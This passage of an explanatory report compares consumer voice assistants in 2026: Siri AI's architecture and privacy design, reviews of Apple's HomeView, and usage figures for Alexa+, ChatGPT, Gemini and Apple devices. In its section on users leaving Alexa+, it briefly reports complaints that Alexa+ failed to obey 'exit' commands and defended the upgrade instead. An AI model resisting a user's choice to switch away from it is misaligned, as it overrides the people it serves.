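AFM 3 Core Advanced, Apple's most advanced on-device model, uses a variation on "mixture of experts", a design in which only some parts of the model work on each piece of text. It needs much less working memory than an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, which matters on a phone. Even so, when Apple announced it, the only iPhones that could run it were the iPhone Air, the 17 Pro and the 17 Pro Max. People with older supported phones get Siri AI without its most expressive voices and most accurate dictation.

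### What happens to a private question

Suppose someone asks Siri AI, "What time's the flight again?" and the answer is in an email from the airline. A component that Apple calls the system orchestrator can search the Spotlight index, which helps it find emails, messages and other personal items. It can also use the App Toolbox, presumably a catalog of the actions that apps offer. Both the index and the toolbox work entirely on the device. A language model then puts the departure time into a sentence.

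The phone's own models do the simple tasks. The phone sends harder ones to Private Cloud Compute, a system of servers that Apple introduced in 2024 to process personal requests without keeping them. Apple originally ran the system only in its own data centers, but now also does some of the work on Google Cloud, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. The Google servers use Nvidia hardware, Willison noted, so they probably run AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the only one of the five models that Apple designed for Nvidia processors.

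Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* lists five requirements for these servers, and the requirements also apply at Google. "Stateless computation" means that a server uses the data only to answer the request, then discards it. "Enforceable guarantees" are limits built into the technology rather than dependent on employees following a policy. "No privileged runtime access" means that not even Apple's engineers can look inside a running server. "Non-targetability" is meant to stop an attacker from singling out one person's requests, and "verifiable transparency" lets outside researchers check the software.

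Private Cloud Compute also uses anonymous sign-in and relays to make it harder to link a request to a person, Carroll writes. But a request can still identify someone if it includes, for example, a name and a flight number, so it matters more that the server keeps nothing. An Echo, by contrast, sends Amazon a recording of every request, and Amazon can connect it to the customer's account. Apple's promise is also easier to check than an ordinary privacy policy, because outside experts can inspect the system and report any violation.

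### Tests on the phone

The early reviews were of a developer beta, so some of the faults they describe may have been fixed. In Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Siri AI*, the reviewer asked Siri AI to find the efficiency results for an electric Audi in one of the site's articles and compare them with those for a Lucid. It did this without a mistake, though it often struggled with follow-up questions. Cult of Mac's reviewer repeated Apple's demonstrations and then asked similar questions about their own information, nearly all of which worked just as well. 9to5Mac's *Joanna Stern spent one week with new Siri AI* also describes a very good first week. *The New Siri AI*, a blog post from the same summer, called the assistant "reliably intelligent" despite some glitches, and found it good enough to replace other chatbots for everyday questions.

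David Pogue, who had found that Alexa+ got only about half of 135 tasks right, gave the finished Siri AI 125 requests in September, ranging from "What's my driver's license number?" to "What are people waiting on me for?" He called it "a life changer", according to Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026). Jason Snell, who runs that site, agreed that Siri AI "really works" but noted a few failures in Pogue's results, especially with apps it can't yet connect to well, such as Apple's Health app. Christoffel (2026), *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, uses "over 100" for the prompts Pogue tried, whether or not they worked, so the headline isn't evidence of a success rate of at least 80%.

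In *A Day in the Life of Siri AI*, Pogue (2026) logged his requests over about a day. Of the 14 he describes, 12 worked. Siri AI gave him his flight time while he was packing, found his hotel loyalty number at the front desk, and used his photos to identify a barbecue restaurant he had visited on an earlier trip to Austin. But it couldn't find a picture of him with Tim Cook, and when he asked for the nearest food of any kind, it directed him to a vending machine inside a locked federal building.

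Pogue chose a busy day to show what Siri AI could do, so 12 out of 14 probably overstates how well it usually works. The comparison with Alexa+ is also uneven, because many of his Alexa+ tasks involved outside services, while most of his logged Siri AI requests asked it to look something up, and none asked it to book or buy anything. Still, the same demanding reviewer would now rather ask Siri than open an app, while he called Alexa+ "a buggy embarrassment".

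In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, the long annual review on the website MacStories, Viticci (2026) is less enthusiastic about the technology. He finds Apple's models worse than the competition and wouldn't replace ChatGPT with Siri AI for anything beyond a simple factual question. He still calls it "a breath of fresh air", because it is built into the phone, has information about its owner and can use the apps already installed. Access to someone's email lets a weaker model answer "When is my flight?" when a stronger model without that access can't.

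Complaints since the release resemble those about Alexa+ and Gemini for Home. In *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, Heer (2026) considers the new Siri very capable, but says it takes several seconds to pause audio, which should be instant. In *Siri Successes and Failures*, podfeet (2026) reports that Siri AI needed only a second or two to find an email proving a donation to an app's developer the year before. But it has become "very hit or miss" during long walks, when the writer relies on it, often while listening to podcasts.

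Two users are too few to show how common these problems are. But Apple is the third company whose assistant seems to have become worse at simple commands after moving to a language model, even though Apple took two extra years and started over. Apple could use a simpler program to handle "pause", as Amazon does with "Alexa, stop".

### HomeView and HomePod

Apple's home display was rumored for so long that some articles still call it a rumor. Particle.news' *Apple Reportedly Pushes Smart Home Display to September 2026 Over Siri Delays* summarized a Bloomberg report that Apple had finished the hardware months earlier and was waiting for the new Siri. Apple announced HomeView on 13 October and began selling it a month later.

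HomeView has a 7-inch square screen and comes in tabletop and wall versions, each $299, according to Gizchina's *Apple HomeView Has a Great Screen and Weak Siri* (2026). It is sold in the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, India and a few other countries. After a week with one on his kitchen counter, Horaczek (2026) wrote in *Apple HomeView smart home hub review* that it looks like a cross between an old iMac and a giant Apple Watch.

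Reviewers disagree about how useful the Apple HomeView is. Steele (2026), in *Apple HomeView review*, found it convenient for various household tasks, and TechRadar's *I spent 8 days with an Apple HomeView in my kitchen* reports that two of the displays led the reviewer to reach for an iPhone less often. Tom's Guide's *I tested the Apple HomeView for a week* reports that the reviewer had expected a lot more. According to Gizchina's summary of the first reviews, most reviewers disliked Siri AI on the device because it was slow and gave wrong answers.

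That verdict is surprising, since the assistant got such good reviews on the iPhone two months earlier. The processor probably isn't to blame, since HomeView has an A18 chip, like the iPhone 16. More likely, people ask for different things in a kitchen. They want music and timers, and they notice delays. The lookups that impressed Pogue depend on one person's email and photos, and a family display first has to determine whose email to search. HomeView's camera can recognize faces, according to Digital Trends, which could help.

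Siri AI is reaching Apple's other home devices in stages. It came with the new Apple TV 4K in November, and the previous model was due to get it with the tvOS 27.2 software update, according to MacRumors' *Apple Home*. This contradicts part of iPhone in Canada's *Apple to Launch New Siri AI Smart Home Devices This Fall* (2026), which reported in July, citing Bloomberg, that both the Apple TV and the HomePod mini, Apple's small speaker, needed faster chips to run Siri AI.

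The HomePod, Apple's closest equivalent to an Echo, was missing from the list of supported devices in June. Apple now sells a second-generation HomePod mini and promotes Siri AI on the same page, but MacRumors reported in October that some of Apple's home products would not have Siri AI at launch. Anyone buying a HomePod for the new assistant should check that the model already has it, and shouldn't count on an old HomePod mini getting it later.

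Apple has also announced cameras, thermostats, sensors and a door lock, developed with LG and Schneider Electric. Two other plans are unconfirmed. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman expects Apple to release its own security camera in 2027, and a Reddit user found signs in HomeView's software that the display may also serve as one. Gurman has a good record on this subject. In July he correctly described HomeView's size, shape and two versions, although an earlier Bloomberg report had given September as its release date.

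Apple requires an iCloud+ storage plan for written descriptions of camera recordings, MacRumors reports. The plan costs $9.99 a month for one camera and $59.99 for five. The five-camera plan costs three times as much as Google's Advanced plan.

### What Amazon gained from the delay

Amazon gained little on phones from Siri's delay. Apple had nothing comparable to Alexa+ between 4 February and 14 September, but iPhone owners who wanted to talk to an AI could already use ChatGPT. Many people also have both an iPhone and an Echo in the kitchen, so a better Siri wouldn't necessarily have replaced the Echo.

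In the home, the gap lasted over nine months, until HomeView went on sale. Until then, buyers could get an Echo Show with Alexa+ or a Google display with Gemini, but Apple sold nothing similar. If Bloomberg was right that Apple had finished the hardware long before, the Siri delay kept Apple's display out of stores for most of 2026.

HomeView is now a serious alternative, partly because of how Amazon charges for Alexa+. An Echo Show 11 at its August price plus a year of Prime costs about $389, or $90 more than a HomeView. A household that already has Prime would save $50 by choosing the Echo and get a larger screen. Amazon's head start was also less useful than it might have been, because Alexa+ still had trouble with music and timers for much of that time. Amazon also earns money when people shop and book through Alexa+, which Siri AI does little to replace.

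Amazon still has its lead in the EU. Alexa+ has been in Early Access in five EU countries since July at the latest. As of mid-November, Apple still wasn't selling HomeView there because it hadn't released Siri AI for the device.

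## How many people use each assistant, and can the figures be compared?

ChatGPT has the largest audience, with 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users by October. Amazon has said only that tens of millions of customers joined the trial of Alexa+, and Apple counts devices instead of users. None of these figures measures how many people talk to an assistant at home.

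### From "tens of millions" to "hundreds of millions"

Alexa+ had reached 100,000 users by spring 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon’s Alexa+ Rolled Out to 100,000 Users, CEO Andy Jassy Reveals*. In January 2026, Amazon said that Alexa+ had grown to "tens of millions of customers", which could mean 20 million or 90 million. In its February release notice, Amazon used the same phrase for everyone who had ever joined Early Access, including people who tried Alexa+ for a day and went back to the original Alexa.

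Amazon's newest figure is much larger but vaguer. When it introduced new Echo devices on 28 October, Amazon wrote that "hundreds of millions of customers are using the new Alexa experiences". Jassy had told investors almost the same thing in July.

The "hundreds of millions" figure is almost certainly higher than the number of people using Alexa+. eMarketer forecasts about 77 million US users in 2026 across all versions of Alexa. Even if all of them used Alexa+, it would need more than 120 million users abroad to reach 200 million, the minimum for "hundreds of millions". At the time, Canada was the only other country where Alexa+ had left Early Access. The "new Alexa experiences" therefore probably include Alexa for Shopping, which more than 400 million customers used in a year, according to Constantin.

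In October 2024, before Amazon released Alexa+, Panos Panay had already told Fortune (2024) that "hundreds of millions of people" had a relationship with Alexa. He used the phrase again in TechRadar's *'It's astonishing to watch the usage patterns' on Alexa+* to explain why Amazon was being cautious about the full release. So the October 2026 statement isn't evidence that the audience has grown.

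In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Amazon (2026) counted more than 300 million users of its shopping assistant, then called Rufus. It gave no user count for Alexa+, only prices, features and compatible devices. Companies tend to publish their most flattering numbers, so the count for Alexa+ was probably less impressive. Amazon may also have thought it was too early to publish one, because it had opened Alexa+ to all US customers only the day before the results.

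### Twice as much or four times as much?

In its February notice, Amazon said that customers were interacting with Alexa+ "more than twice as much overall" as with the original Alexa. A few months earlier, Technology Magazine's *How is Andy Jassy Driving Amazon’s AI and Cloud Expansion?* (2025) had reported that customers were using Alexa+ four times more than the original.

The Technology Magazine article covered Amazon's results for the third quarter of 2025, in which Amazon (2025) said that customers engaged with Alexa+ "two times more than the original Alexa". Amazon gave a figure of four times only for discovering audio content through conversation, engaging with photos, and completing shopping conversations that ended in a purchase. Its figure for use on Fire TV was 2.5 times. Technology Magazine seems to have applied the fourfold figure to the whole assistant.

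An activity can quadruple without adding much to total use if people rarely did it before. A family that used to ask its Echo Show for photos once a month and now asks four times has added only three requests a month.

In his April 2026 letter to Amazon shareholders, Jassy gave figures for more common activities. Customers were talking to Alexa twice as much, but they streamed only 25% more music and used smart-home functions 50% more. Suppose a household used to make 100 requests a week: 40 for music, 40 for lamps and other devices, and 20 for everything else. If requests for music and devices grew at Jassy's rates, they would rise to 50 and 60. For the total to double to 200, requests for everything else would have to rise from 20 to 90.

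The amount of music streamed isn't the same as the number of music requests, so this is only a rough guide. But it suggests that most of the additional use is for questions, conversation and errands, which reviewers say Alexa+ handles better than its predecessor. Use for music and lamps rose less, but it did rise, so the failures reviewers found haven't driven customers as a group away from those tasks.

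The overall figure has barely changed in a year. Amazon put it at two times in October 2025 and in January and April 2026, then at "two to three times" in October 2026, a range it had already given GeekWire in February. A steady figure may be a good result, because most early users had asked for Alexa+, while many later ones were upgraded automatically and were probably less enthusiastic.

Amazon doesn't say in these statements whom it is comparing. Doubling is an impressive result if Amazon compares each household with itself before the upgrade. But if it compares Alexa+ users with people still on the original Alexa, part of the difference may only reflect who joined the trial. Its figures for Alexa for Shopping have the same problem.

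### ChatGPT weekly, Gemini monthly

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* on 29 September 2026. That is the company's total, and most of those people presumably use ChatGPT. Tech.eu reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and Jassy's letter put the number at over 900 million in April 2026. ChatGPT's audience has therefore grown by up to half in a year.

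Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced on 28 October that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026) gives 650 million for the year before.

A service's monthly user count is normally higher than its weekly count because it includes people who use the service only occasionally. Suppose 60 people use a chatbot every week and another 40 use it in just one week of each month, with ten of those 40 using it in any given week. The company could truthfully report 100 monthly users or 70 weekly users.

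Anyone who used ChatGPT during a week also used it during that month, so its monthly audience must be at least as large as its weekly one. If Gemini has only slightly more than a billion monthly users, ChatGPT is ahead on either measure, though the figures can't show by how much.

Both totals combine people who speak with people who type. If only 5% of OpenAI's weekly users talked to ChatGPT, that would be 60 million people, roughly comparable to the "tens of millions" given for Alexa+. ChatGPT could therefore already have as many voice users as Alexa+, even if speaking is a minor part of how people use it.

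Google's figure of one billion users is also a poor guide to the competition between smart speakers. It counts people who use the Gemini app, a chatbot used mainly on phones and computers, whether or not they own a Google speaker. Gemini for Home, the closest competitor to Alexa+, may have a far smaller audience.

### Apple's devices

In January 2026, Apple reported more than 2.5 billion active devices. The total includes iPhones, iPads, Macs and watches, so a person with one of each counts four times. It also predates Siri AI by almost eight months.

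Apple's total doesn't show what share of these devices can run Siri AI. Many older iPhones can't, so the share is well below 100%. If it were 30%, or 750 million devices, and owners had two such devices each on average, about 375 million people could use Siri AI. That number would still include people in China and most owners in the EU, who would have to be subtracted because Apple doesn't offer Siri AI on their iPhones.

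The result would still be the number of people who could use Siri AI, many of whom may never do so. That is closer to Jassy's 600 million "active endpoints" for Alexa than to OpenAI's weekly users. In January, Amazon gave nearly the same number for Alexa devices that customers had bought, which is a different measure because it includes speakers that people have thrown away.

### One family, counted four ways

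A hypothetical family of two parents and a teenager has three Echo speakers, a Fire TV, three iPhones and one Prime membership. Both parents use ChatGPT every week, and the teenager opened the Gemini app once in October to check some homework.

For the same family, OpenAI would count two weekly users, Google one monthly user and Apple three active devices. Amazon would count at least four endpoints, but it doesn't define "customer", so the family could be one Alexa+ customer or three. If Amazon counts accounts, its figures understate how many people talk to Alexa+. OpenAI may overstate its users, because someone with separate work and home accounts could count twice.

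The parents open ChatGPT because they want to use it, but they may have Alexa+ only because Amazon upgraded their speakers. If they keep asking for a ten-minute timer every evening, they now use Alexa+ without having decided to. A billion people choosing to open an app is stronger evidence of demand than the same number receiving a new version of something they already had.

Apple delivers Siri AI through a software update, so a person who has always used Siri for alarms can become a Siri AI user without looking for a new assistant. Some Gemini for Home users may prefer Google Assistant but be unable to go back to it.

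### Surveys, forecasts and market shares

Independent surveys avoid some of these problems because researchers choose the question and ask people directly. Pew Research Center's *5 things to know about Americans and their smart speakers* (2019) reported that a quarter of the 4,272 US adults surveyed in June 2019 said they had a smart speaker at home. In a Pew survey of 5,123 adults in February and March 2025, 34% said they had ever used ChatGPT.

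ChatGPT had reached a larger share of adults in a little over two years than smart speakers had in almost five. But "ever used" includes people who tried ChatGPT once in 2023, while someone with a speaker at home may use it ten times a day. Both surveys predate the US release of Alexa+, and Pew's ChatGPT result came before most of the growth OpenAI has reported since.

Forecasts for smart speakers have a poor record. In 2017, Juniper Research predicted that 55% of US households would have one by 2022. In January 2022, Edison Research surveyed about 1,500 people aged 12 and over for *The Infinite Dial 2022*, and 35% said they owned a smart speaker. Some may not have counted a speaker that belonged to someone else in their household, so the forecast may have been closer than it looks. Still, Juniper seems to have assumed that the rapid early growth would continue.

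eMarketer's record is a reason to be careful with its forecast for Alexa. It also expected the automatic upgrade to bring Alexa+ to a majority of those 77 million people, which would be at least 39 million. Amazon's February figure of "tens of millions" is consistent with that but too vague to confirm it.

Market shares can mislead too, because they may be based on speakers sold in one quarter or on all speakers in use. eMarketer's 70% figure for Alexa dates from 2017, before Apple sold a smart speaker, and is too old to describe the market in 2026. A newer figure would also need careful reading, because Google released a new speaker in June.

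A company's share of speakers in use is more relevant here than its share of sales, because the new assistants also run on old speakers. Suppose Americans have 100 million speakers in use, 30 million of them from Google. If Google then sells half of the 5 million speakers that people buy in one quarter, journalists could report that it has 50% of the market. But if nobody throws an old speaker away, its share of speakers in use rises only from 30% to 31%.

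### How many people have left Alexa+?

The best figure still comes from Amazon, which said in February 2026 that a low single-digit percentage of people had gone back to the original Alexa. That figure covers the trial before the full US release.

Amazon's figures may also miss some people who tried to leave Alexa+. TechRepublic reported that after the automatic upgrades in January, some people complained on Reddit that the command "Alexa, exit Alexa+" had failed, even after several attempts. A handful wrote that Alexa+ had responded by defending the upgrade. If Amazon counts only successful switches, it would count these people as customers who stayed.

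People who stop using their speakers without turning Alexa+ off could make average use look better. Suppose one hundred households each make ten requests a day to the original Alexa. After the upgrade, twenty stop using their speakers and the other eighty each make twenty requests a day. Use per active household has doubled, but total use has risen by only 60%, from 1,000 requests a day to 1,600.

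Amazon could rule this out by publishing the share of households upgraded in a given month that still use Alexa+ three or six months later. It would help to separate households that asked for Alexa+ from those that Amazon upgraded automatically. A comparison with households still on the original Alexa would show how many would have stopped using their speakers anyway.

### The figures side by side

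| Company | Measure | Period | Figure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Customers who joined Alexa+ Early Access | March 2025 to February 2026 | Tens of millions | How many still use it, and everyone who got it later |
| Amazon | Customers using "new Alexa experiences" | October 2026, no period given | Hundreds of millions | How many use Alexa+ itself |
| Amazon | Active endpoints for any version of Alexa | April 2026 | 600 million | The number of people, and which version they use |
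| Amazon | US users of any version of Alexa, as forecast by eMarketer | 2026 | About 77 million | Other countries, and the share with Alexa+ |
| OpenAI | Weekly users | September 2026 | 1.2 billion | How many speak instead of typing |
| Google | Monthly users of the Gemini app | October 2026 | Over 1 billion | Weekly use, and how many homes have Gemini for Home |
| Apple | Active devices of all kinds | January 2026 | Over 2.5 billion | The number of people, and the share of devices that can run Siri AI |
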